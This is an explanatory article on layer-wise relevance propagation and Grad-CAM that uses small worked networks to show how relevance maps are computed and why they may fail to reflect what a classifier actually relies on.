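# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Grad-CAM: whether relevance maps show how a model reasons

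## What is a relevance map, and what would make it faithful?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) are methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "boat". Either method takes the network, the photograph and the label, and returns a relevance map, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it counted towards the label. The parts can be pixels, larger patches of an image or, in text, tokens (words or fragments of words). People usually view the map as a colour overlay, and often call it a "heatmap" or "saliency map". LRP dates from 2015 and Grad-CAM from 2016.

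People want relevance maps because a network can reach high test accuracy by exploiting some accident of its data. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point to medicine and self-driving cars as fields where somebody has to guarantee that the model relies on the correct features. LRP and Grad-CAM both give post-hoc explanations, meaning that they explain a finished model without changing it. Montavon and colleagues seek only a "functional understanding" of how inputs lead to outputs and leave the model's inner workings aside, a limit that is easy to forget when looking at a heatmap.

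### A classifier small enough to work by hand

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. In image networks the function is typically the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples.

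A simple example is a network that distinguishes vertical from horizontal strokes in an image of three by three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its first layer is convolutional, meaning that it slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes an activation at every position. One filter covers two pixels, one above the other, with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5. It fits in six places, so it produces a grid of six activations, called its feature map (the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "activation map"). A second filter, with the same weights and bias, covers two pixels side by side. The class score for "vertical" is four times the sum of the first filter's feature map, and the score for "horizontal" is four times the sum of the second's.

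Suppose the input image has a white middle column and is black everywhere else. The upright filter gives 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 over the top two pixels of the column, and again over the bottom two. Everywhere else it gives −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The side-by-side filter never covers more than one white pixel, so its feature map is all zeros. "Vertical" scores 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 and "horizontal" scores 0.

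A final step, the softmax, would turn these scores into probabilities of about 98% and 2%. Grad-CAM and many related methods use the class score instead. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the score for visualising classes because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of the others fall. Their network had 1,000 classes rather than two, but the same kind of arithmetic applies.

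The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. If the centre pixel brightens by 0.01, both active positions of the upright filter go up by 0.01, so the "vertical" score goes up by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. The gradient for that pixel is therefore 0.08 / 0.01 = 8. A single backward pass through a network computes the gradients for all its inputs, which is why many explanation methods use them.

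### What "this pixel mattered" can mean

A one-line formula is enough to show the ambiguity. Let y = 3a + 2, with a = 4, so that y = 14.

- The output's sensitivity to a is the gradient, 3.
- The contribution of a, its share of the 14, is 3 × 4 = 12, and the remaining 2 belongs to the constant. Assigning such shares to inputs is one common sense of the word attribution.
- The removal effect of a is the change in y when a goes to zero: 14 − 2 = 12.

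Sensitivity can rank inputs in the opposite order from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which final capital equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. An extra dollar adds $10 if it goes into the second investment and only $1.05 if it goes into the first. But if the owner put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Montavon and colleagues draw the same contrast for images. A gradient shows what makes an image more or less a car, while a division of the score shows what makes it a car.

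Share and removal effect are both 12 in the formula because the formula is linear. In a nonlinear network they come apart, as the stroke classifier already shows. One reasonable way to share out its score of 4 is to credit each active filter position with the 2 points it supplies and split them equally between the two white pixels it covers. (LRP is a family of rules for making splits like this, layer by layer.) For the white column the numbers are:

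| | Top pixel | Centre pixel | Bottom pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Share of the score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Removal effect (pixel set to black) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Each row would give the same heatmap if it were scaled to its own maximum and drawn in colour, but the rows mean quite different things about the network. Blacking out the centre pixel removes the whole score because both active positions need that pixel, even though its share is only half.

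In other cases, different methods produce different relevance maps. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other is enough by itself, and the gradient is also zero. Both measures therefore assign no relevance to either input, although setting both to zero would change the output to 0. The paper proposes a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, here all zeros, and credits a and b with one half each.

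There is also more than one defensible way to divide a score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider the smaller of two numbers, min(a, b), with a = 1 and b = 3. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along the straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, and gives all the credit to a. A cost-sharing rule from economics gives half to each. They concede that a preference for either answer "seems somewhat subjective". Setting either number to zero lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1.

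Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. They compared removal of one input at a time with four attribution methods, including a variant of LRP. For all of these methods, the scores of any set of inputs add up to the effect of removing the whole set only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot record how inputs interact.

Removing a pixel poses a problem, because something has to replace it. Painting pixels black erases a white stroke on a black background but leaves a black stroke on white unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore define an attribution relative to a chosen baseline, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. The amount removed also matters. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the map was concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

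### Faithfulness and plausibility

Looking at a relevance map does not show whether it is right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person.

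Their example of plausibility alone is a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies a reason for each of the model's decisions. The reasons will sound human, but nothing ties them to the model's calculation. They also imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these maps than without them, since a sensible-looking map would signal a correct answer, but the maps would still misrepresent what the model used. So even a measured benefit to users is not evidence of faithfulness.

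A map can also be faithful but implausible. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found that its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Hardly anyone would accept a hairstyle as a reason for calling somebody a nurse. But if the network did rely on hair, the map was faithful, and it was useful because it was implausible.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Ancona and colleagues add that judging maps by eye favours methods whose output fits the viewer's expectations over methods that may reflect the network more closely.

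Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model, but nobody could read that for a deep network, and anything shorter leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that strict faithfulness is out of reach and want explanations judged by their degree of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks and kinds of input. They also note that reading a heatmap as faithful assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, and they do not endorse that assumption.

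"What the model did" can mean either the function it computed or the steps it took to compute it. Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but get there by different steps. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that an attribution method should then return identical maps for both, because credit for an output should not depend on details of implementation. This requirement is sensible if the map is meant to describe the function from inputs to outputs. However, maps that meet it cannot show which of the two procedures a network used, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn how a model reasons.

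More recent definitions replace "reflects" with something measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls an attribution faithful, with respect to a stated family of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind that training prepared the model for. Without the second condition, a change in output may show only how the network reacts to unfamiliar input, such as a photograph with a grey square in it. Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods, including Grad-CAM, cannot guarantee both conditions. They work at Guide Labs and offer the company's model as the remedy, but the definition does not depend on that model.

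For the stroke classifier, the row of removal effects correctly predicts how much the score falls when one pixel goes black. For all three pixels together, it predicts a fall of 8, but the score can fall by only 4. The row of shares correctly predicts that total fall, but not the effect of blackening any single pixel. Each row is therefore faithful only for some interventions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a similar argument about the explanations that language models write of their own answers. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Across 18 models, such explanations improved observers' accuracy by between 11% and 37% of the greatest possible improvement. The study did not involve heatmaps, but the same principle applies to them. If a map does not help its reader predict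 what the model will do, the reader has learned little about the model from it.

### From the map to the rule

Someone who offers a relevance map as evidence may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the map describes the computation, meaning its scores correspond to something the network did with this input. A stronger claim is that the model relies on the marked region, so changing that region would change the output. The strongest is that the model applies the rule that concerns the region.

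These need separate evidence. In the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, a map that assigns half the relevance to each input is a fair description of the calculation, yet the output does not depend on either input while the other is present. Inferring the rule from the region is an even larger step. One candidate rule for the stroke classifier is that a stroke counts as vertical only if all three pixels of a column are white. The rule's region, the part of the image a person must inspect to apply it, is the column. Every map in the table falls exactly there, and blacking out the column lowers the score from 4 to 0. Blacking out only the bottom pixel removes the stroke under this rule, but the network still gives "vertical" a score of 2 against 0 for "horizontal", and answers "vertical". The network was responding to two white pixels, one above the other, which no map of the full stroke would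 have shown.

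## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

LRP divides a class score among the parts of an input, so its maps show shares of that score, like the middle row of the stroke classifier's table. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) defined the method by a constraint called conservation, which requires each layer's relevance scores to add up to the class score. Many ways of dividing a score satisfy this constraint, so two LRP maps of the same network and photograph can look quite different.

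### The backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the program stores every activation. If neuron j has an input i with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ, the contribution of i to j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The sum of all the contributions to j, plus its bias, is zⱼ, the input to the neuron's ReLU. The backward pass then has four steps.

1. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its class score, and the relevance of every other output neuron to zero.
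2. Share out the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron among its inputs. Under the basic rule, LRP-0, input i receives (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.
3. For each neuron in the lower layer, add up the shares that arrive from all the neurons it feeds. The sum is that neuron's relevance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, one layer at a time, down to the pixels.

In *Tutorial*, Montavon (2016) applies this procedure to VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes, using a photograph of a castle. The network scores "castle" at 11.03, "church" at 9.52 and "traffic light" at 7.06. The procedure starts with a relevance of 11.03 at the castle neuron and zero at the other 999. In the resulting map, the outline of the castle has positive relevance, meaning evidence for the class, while a traffic sign and a roof at the left have negative relevance, meaning evidence against it. The computation takes about as long as one gradient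 calculation.

Step 2 divides the relevance of a neuron's output among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions, without using the ReLU. As Bach and colleagues point out, the method therefore works even for activation functions that have no gradient.

Montavon and colleagues compare the process to current in an electrical circuit, where the amount flowing into each junction equals the amount flowing out. The comparison describes conservation well, but conservation alone does not make a map useful. Any information an LRP map gives about a network comes from the rule in step 2. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two useless maps that conserve relevance perfectly: one spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give another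 example, in which each input to a linear classifier gets a share in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. The shares add up to the right total, but every input gets the same sign as the output, so no pixel can count against the class.

### A network with two inputs

A small network is enough to show how much the rule matters. It has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and no biases:

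- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1
- y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 5

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. h₁ contributes 6 to y and h₂ contributes −1, so h₁ receives a relevance of 6 and h₂ receives −1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. They contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂. The +1 is positive because x₂ reduces the activation of a neuron that lowers the output. The totals are 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 4 + 1 = 5 for x₂.

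Another common rule keeps only positive contributions. Only h₁ contributes positively to the output, so it gets all 5 points and h₂ gets none. Both inputs contribute positively to h₁, in the ratio 1 to 2, so x₁ gets 1.67 points and x₂ gets 3.33.

LRP-0 gave x₁ zero relevance, but removing x₁ changes the output. If x₁ is 0, h₁ falls to 2, h₂ switches off, and y drops from 5 to 4. The score is zero because LRP-0 describes the network in its present state, with h₂ on. In that state, raising x₁ increases y through h₁ and decreases it through h₂ by the same amount, so y stays at 5 as x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5, h₂ is off, nothing offsets the path through h₁, and y begins to fall.

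The positive-only rule does give x₁ some relevance, but only because it leaves out h₂, and the score is 1.67 when the effect of removing x₁ is 1. The score for x₂ is too low, at 3.33, since setting x₂ to zero reduces y from 5 to 0. No rule that conserves relevance can match both removal effects, because they add up to 6 and the scores must add up to 5. The choice of LRP rule therefore determines which effects the map will be wrong about, and a reader who takes zero relevance to mean that the output does not depend on an input will sometimes be mistaken.

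### Where biases take relevance

Unlike the two-input network, real networks have biases. Neuron j's bias, bⱼ, is part of zⱼ but doesn't come from any input. Bach and colleagues show that under LRP-0 the shares that leave neuron j add up to Rⱼ × (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), so a positive bias absorbs some of the relevance and a negative bias adds to it.

The effect is large in the stroke classifier because its biases are strongly negative. Each active filter position has zⱼ = 0.5 and a relevance of 2. LRP-0 gives each of its two white pixels (1 / 0.5) × 2 = 4 points of relevance and gives the bias −6. Over the whole column, the pixels receive 4, 8 and 4, which adds up to 16 points for a score of 4. The biases receive the other −12, which no heatmap displays.

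Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's portion over the inputs. Dividing −6 equally between two pixels reduces each 4 to 1, so the column gets 1, 2 and 1, the "share of the score" in the earlier table. Leaving the bias out of zⱼ has the same effect here, as does the positive-only rule, which drops the bias because it is negative.

Treatment of the bias varies. Montavon's code keeps it in the denominator. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write the rule without it and can therefore call the rule conservative. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, require only approximate conservation, because biases may be an unexplainable part of the function. The total of an LRP map therefore need not equal the class score, and the gap can be several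 times the score.

### When LRP-0 is only gradient times input

In the two-input network, the gradient of y is 0 with respect to x₁ and 2.5 with respect to x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input's value gives 0 and 5, which equal the LRP-0 scores. The products also equal the LRP-0 scores in the stroke classifier, where the white pixels have brightness 1 and gradients of 4, 8 and 4.

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trace this theorem to work by Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016. The proof goes down the network one layer at a time. The equality holds at the output, where the gradient is 1. If it holds in one layer, dividing the relevance Rⱼ of an active neuron j by zⱼ leaves the gradient, because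 the neuron's activation equals zⱼ. LRP-0 multiplies this gradient by aᵢwᵢⱼ and sums over all j. By the chain rule, the sum is aᵢ times the gradient with respect to aᵢ, so the equality also holds one layer down. Inactive neurons have zero activation and pass on neither relevance nor gradient.

The scores equal gradient times input only if every layer uses LRP-0 and zⱼ includes the bias. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of a feature map, must also pass relevance back the same way they pass the gradient. If the network has no biases, the scores add up to the output exactly. This is because, as Montavon and colleagues explain, doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and a piecewise linear function with that property equals the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its gradient.

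For an ordinary ReLU network, LRP-0 therefore gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. It also shares the gradient's main defect, noise. A ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space, but the gradient differs from region to region, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In a deep network, a tiny change to the image can cross into another region, where the output is nearly the same but the gradient is not. Researchers call this "gradient shattering". The switch in h₂ at x₁ = 0.5 is one example, and VGG-16 has millions of such switches.

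Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. Under LRP-0, the VGG-16 map is a fine-grained, tangled pattern over both animals that hardly changes with the class. In effect, gradient times input also compares the image with an all-zero one, which is usually far from it, and Samek and colleagues argue that this distance produces spurious negative scores. LRP's developers wanted rules whose scores would change less abruptly than the gradient.

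### The other rules

The **epsilon rule** adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, so that the share of input i becomes zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) when zⱼ is positive and zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) when it is negative. Without ε, a neuron whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel has a zⱼ close to zero, and its inputs can receive very large scores of opposite sign. But ε also absorbs relevance, much as a positive bias does. A very small ε only prevents division by zero and leaves the map close to gradient times input. Larger values reduce the relevance passed back through neurons with weak or contradictory input.

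The **gamma rule** gives extra weight to positive contributions. It replaces each zᵢⱼ with zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺, where zᵢⱼ⁺ is zᵢⱼ if positive and zero otherwise, and divides by the new total. At γ = 0, it is the same as LRP-0. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less, and in the limit the rule keeps only the positive ones.

The **alpha-beta rule** distributes relevance separately to positive and negative contributions. The positive ones share α × Rⱼ in proportion to their size, and the negative ones share −β × Rⱼ in the same way, with α − β = 1 so that the total is still Rⱼ. (Bach and colleagues write α + β = 1 and attach the minus sign to β itself.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output of the two-input network would send 10 points to h₁ and −5 to h₂. These scores still sum to 5, but their absolute values sum to 15. If a neuron has no negative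 contributions, as with h₁, the formula distributes α × Rⱼ with no negative share to offset it, so conservation fails unless the program makes an exception.

The table gives the two-input network's scores when the same rule applies at every layer. The ε is far larger than is usual in practice so that its effect is visible.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.42 | 2.92 | 3.33 |
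| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.21 | 3.79 | 5 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| Removal effect (input set to zero) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Montavon's tutorial uses a special rule for the first layer because pixel values differ from hidden ReLU activations. An activation of zero means that the neuron did not detect its feature, but a pixel value of zero is a shade like any other, and pixel values can be negative after the usual rescaling. For a positive weight, a pixel's contribution is the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest possible value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the distance from the highest possible value. The rule thus measures each pixel against the value that would have lowered the neuron's input most. Suppose a neuron has a weight of −2 on a black pixel and brightness runs from 0 to 1. LRP-0 gives the pixel no relevance, since 0 × −2 = 0, while the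 pixel rule counts a contribution of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2.

This effect is visible in the tutorial's map of a handwritten "3", where two bars of empty background beside the digit have high relevance. White pixels there would probably turn the 3 into an 8, so their absence is evidence for "3". A viewer who expects heatmaps to mark objects could dismiss those bars as noise.

Early LRP work used one rule for the whole network. Later work uses different rules at different depths, a combination Kohlbrenner and colleagues call a composite. Their composite applies LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small ε to the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron takes input from the entire layer below. It applies the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. The layer nearest the pixels gets either the pixel rule or a "flat" rule that divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, regardless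 of how much each contributed. Montavon similarly varies the rules by depth for VGG-16, using γ = 0.25 in the lower layers, a sizeable ε in the middle and LRP-0 at the top. His code also treats max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a block, as if it were averaging. Attention layers, in which activations multiply one another, need further rules.

The composite is designed partly to avoid each rule's known fault. LRP-0 distinguishes between classes but becomes noisy with depth, so the composite uses it in only a few layers. The positive-only rule gives smooth maps, but when applied throughout the network, it produces nearly the same map for every class. In the dog-and-cat photograph, the composite separated the animals, but neither rule did when applied to every layer.

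The composite also adds settings that are not part of the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues varied the number of layers that use the flat rule. With no such layers, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted patterns in the fur, but with the flat rule in the whole convolutional part, it showed a coarse blob over the cat. The network, photograph and class were the same, so the experimenters' choice of rule determined how fine the detail was. Anyone who concludes from such a map that the network "looks at the fur" or "looks at the whole cat" may be describing the effect of that choice.

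### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP can therefore be criticized as a collection of ad hoc rules. Montavon and colleagues conceded in 2015 that the original choice of rules was "mainly heuristic", and proposed a theory, deep Taylor decomposition, from which the rules would follow.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the gradient at that point times the change in that input. If the function is zero at the reference point, only the terms for each input remain, and these can serve as relevance scores. Montavon and colleagues call such a reference a root point. For a "building" detector, they suggest imagining the root point as the input photograph with the building blurred out. The two pictures then differ only in the building, so the surrounding trees and sky receive no relevance.

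A Taylor expansion is hard to apply to a whole network. Finding a nearby root takes a slow search that may fail. A linear expansion may also miss what matters. Samek and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = xy, where near the origin the two inputs affect the output only in combination. The expansion also depends on the gradient, which is noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition tries to avoid these problems by expanding the much simpler function of each neuron separately and passing the results down through the network.

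With h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3, the procedure looks for a point where h₁ is zero. Shrinking both inputs in proportion leads to (0, 0), and the terms are 1 and 2, the same split as before. Moving in the direction of the weights leads to the nearest root, (−0.5, 0.5), and the terms are 1.5 and 1.5. For h₂, lowering only the input with a positive weight leads to (0.5, 2), and x₁ receives all the relevance, as under the positive-only rule. So the familiar rules each follow from a different choice of root. The theory was attractive because it seemed to derive ad hoc rules from calculus. It also gave a reason to prefer the positive-only rule in hidden layers, where ReLU activations cannot be negative, because the root for this rule never has negative coordinates.

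Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the derivation holds, and found that it breaks in two places.

The first concerns where a root point may lie. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only inside the linear patch that contains the input, because the gradient changes outside it. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this restriction still applies when working layer by layer. At each layer, the permitted region is no larger than the linear patch of the remaining network. The usual rules do not ensure that their root points lie inside this region. In the two-input network, the nearest root for h₁ is (−0.5, 0.5), which lies outside the input's patch because neuron h₂ is off there but on at the input. The network's gradient on the side where h₂ is off is (2, 2), not (0, 2.5) as at the input.

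Sixt and Landgraf also measured how often this happens, using a small random network with three layers and ten inputs. For 1,000 inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, the two agreed in only 38.7% of cases, although the theory requires them to agree in all cases. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the reference point did not differ in the output being explained. These results refute a general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, they don't show how often trained networks violate the condition. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more and smaller patches.

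To apply the one-neuron rules in a deep network, the theory treats the relevance of a hidden neuron as its activation times a constant. This shortcut is also doubtful, because the ratio of relevance to activation can change with the input. Under the positive-only rule, h₁ receives 5 points for an activation of 3, a ratio of 5/3. If x₁ is set to zero, h₁ receives 4 points for an activation of 2, a ratio of 2.

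The second problem is more serious, because it would remain even if every root were in the right place. In the first of two cases that Sixt and Landgraf consider, the roots stay fixed while the input moves within its patch. The layer-by-layer calculation then reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input, which the other rules were supposed to improve on.

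If the roots can move with the input, the theory can justify any relevance map. Suppose a neuron has a single input a, weight w and root r, where r may depend on a. Its relevance is w × (a − r), and computing relevance in the layer below requires the gradient of this expression with respect to a. The gradient is w when r is fixed, −w when r moves twice as fast as a, and −4w when r moves five times as fast, even though r can have the same value at the present input in all three cases. The theory sets no limit on how roots move, so the fact that a map can be derived from it is not evidence for that map.

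Sixt and Landgraf's result does not invalidate the LRP formulas, but it refutes the claim, which they found repeated in reviews of the field, that a theoretical foundation makes LRP trustworthy. It also means that the mathematics cannot determine whether x₁ should receive a relevance of 0, 1.21 or 1.67. They note that no set of axioms uniquely determines the deep Taylor rules, whereas axioms do determine Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They also quote a 2019 overview by LRP's developers, which advises readers to inspect the network's layers and "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this is a criterion of plausibility and does not ensure that an explanation is faithful.

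### Choosing rules by measurement

LRP's defenders argue more convincingly that good results are a reason to trust a method. One can try the different rules, measure how well each rule's maps agree with the network's behaviour, and keep the rule whose maps agree best. Many useful engineering techniques had no satisfactory theory when people began to use them.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite quantitatively, saying that earlier papers had supported it only by looking at pictures. They used two networks and two collections, of about 10,000 and 50,000 photographs, in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They scored each method by the fraction of positive relevance that fell inside the box. The composite located objects and separated classes better than the uniform rules did, and they concluded that it "better represents the model's reasoning".

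That conclusion holds only if the network relies on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this by painting over either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with average colours. The class score fell more when the object was covered, most clearly for small objects. This is reasonable evidence that the network relies on the object in the average image. But if it relied on the background in a particular image, the localisation measure would score a faithful map lower than one from a rule that favours objects regardless of what the network used.

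Tests that intervene on the input come closer to measuring faithfulness. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, report that LRP methods have consistently scored well on faithfulness across convolutional networks, transformers and newer designs, but that the reasons are still insufficiently understood ten years after the method appeared. Their analysis offers a partial explanation. Under the positive-only rule, the relevance scores cannot add up to more than the starting amount, however large the network's weights are, whereas gradients can grow with the weights at every layer. This guarantee loosens quickly when β is above zero. At β = 1, their upper limit on total positive relevance is twice the starting amount after one layer and quadruples with each further layer.

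In a 2026 supplement, Binder and colleagues tested a range of settings on three image networks and 1,000 photographs by removing the most relevant parts first and tracking the score. As expected, faithfulness fell when β was too high or γ was too low. A high β lets large positive and negative amounts build up, while a low γ brings the rule back towards LRP-0 and its near-zero denominators.

Measurement can therefore distinguish better settings from worse ones, which deep Taylor decomposition could not do. But it doesn't validate LRP in general. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions, so a γ that does well when patches of a photograph are removed has passed only that kind of test. Good settings also don't carry over from one network to another. Montavon's tutorial code for VGG-16 uses γ = 0.25, while for SwinV2-Tiny, an image transformer, Binder and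 colleagues present γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. Someone who applied the VGG-16 value to the transformer would still get a heatmap, but nothing in it would show that γ was too low by a factor of thousands.

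## How does Grad-CAM compute its map, and where can it mislead?

Grad-CAM avoids most of the choices that LRP requires, such as a rule for each layer, because it does not carry relevance down to the pixels. It stops at a late convolutional layer, scores the positions in that layer's feature maps, and enlarges the resulting grid to cover the image. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For some networks, the grid divides the class score exactly among the positions, but for others, Grad-CAM can give its highest score to a position that counted against the class.

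### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), the exact case that preceded Grad-CAM. CAM was designed for convolutional networks that use global average pooling after the last convolutional layer, which replaces each feature map with its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages.

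The class score in CAM is a weighted sum of feature-map averages, so it can also be written as a sum over positions. Each position contributes the sum of its activations across the feature maps, each multiplied by that map's weight for the class. CAM displays these contributions, which add up to the class score, apart from any bias and a constant factor.

The stroke classifier has this form, but it sums its feature maps instead of averaging them. For the white column, its CAM map for "vertical" shows the 2 points that each active filter position contributes.

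Many networks of the time, including VGG-16, instead ended in several fully connected layers. To use CAM on such networks, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with average pooling and a single output layer, then trained the modified network further. This usually lowered classification performance by 1–2%, and the maps explained the modified network, not the original.

### The algorithm

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted similar maps without changing the network. Grad-CAM has five steps.

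1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the image through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every activation Aₖ(i, j) in that layer, where k is the feature map and (i, j) is the position.
3. Average the gradients over the Z positions of each feature map, to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)).
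5. Scale the grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image.

In a network built for CAM, feature map k affects the score only through its average, which has weight wₖ. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, and so is its average, αₖ. Scaling the map removes the factor 1/Z. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the ReLU is the only difference between CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of such a network.

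This covers many widely used networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*).

### How averaging can reverse the evidence

In other networks the gradient can differ from position to position, and step 3 discards those differences. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single 2×2 feature map, and the class score is a weighted sum of its four activations.

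| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Weight (equal to the gradient) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | 8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, before scaling | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The average gradient is 4/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM returns the feature map unchanged, with its peak at the top right. But that cell lowered the score. Setting its activation to zero would raise the score from 4 to 8.

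Even the weight of an inactive cell affects the map. If the bottom-right weight were −7 instead of 1, the score and all four contributions would stay the same, because the activation there is zero. But the average gradient would become −1, and the map would be blank after the ReLU.

A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and errors in some may offset errors in others. But as Draelos and Carin point out, Grad-CAM can add each feature map to its sum only with its pattern unchanged or inverted, regardless of the gradients at individual positions.

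### What the other steps discard

Grad-CAM describes a single layer of the network. Earlier layers affect the map only through the activations they produce at that layer, and later layers only through the gradient, which treats them as if they were linear. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to features such as object parts and its activations still preserve where those features are. In their examples, localization got steadily worse at shallower layers.

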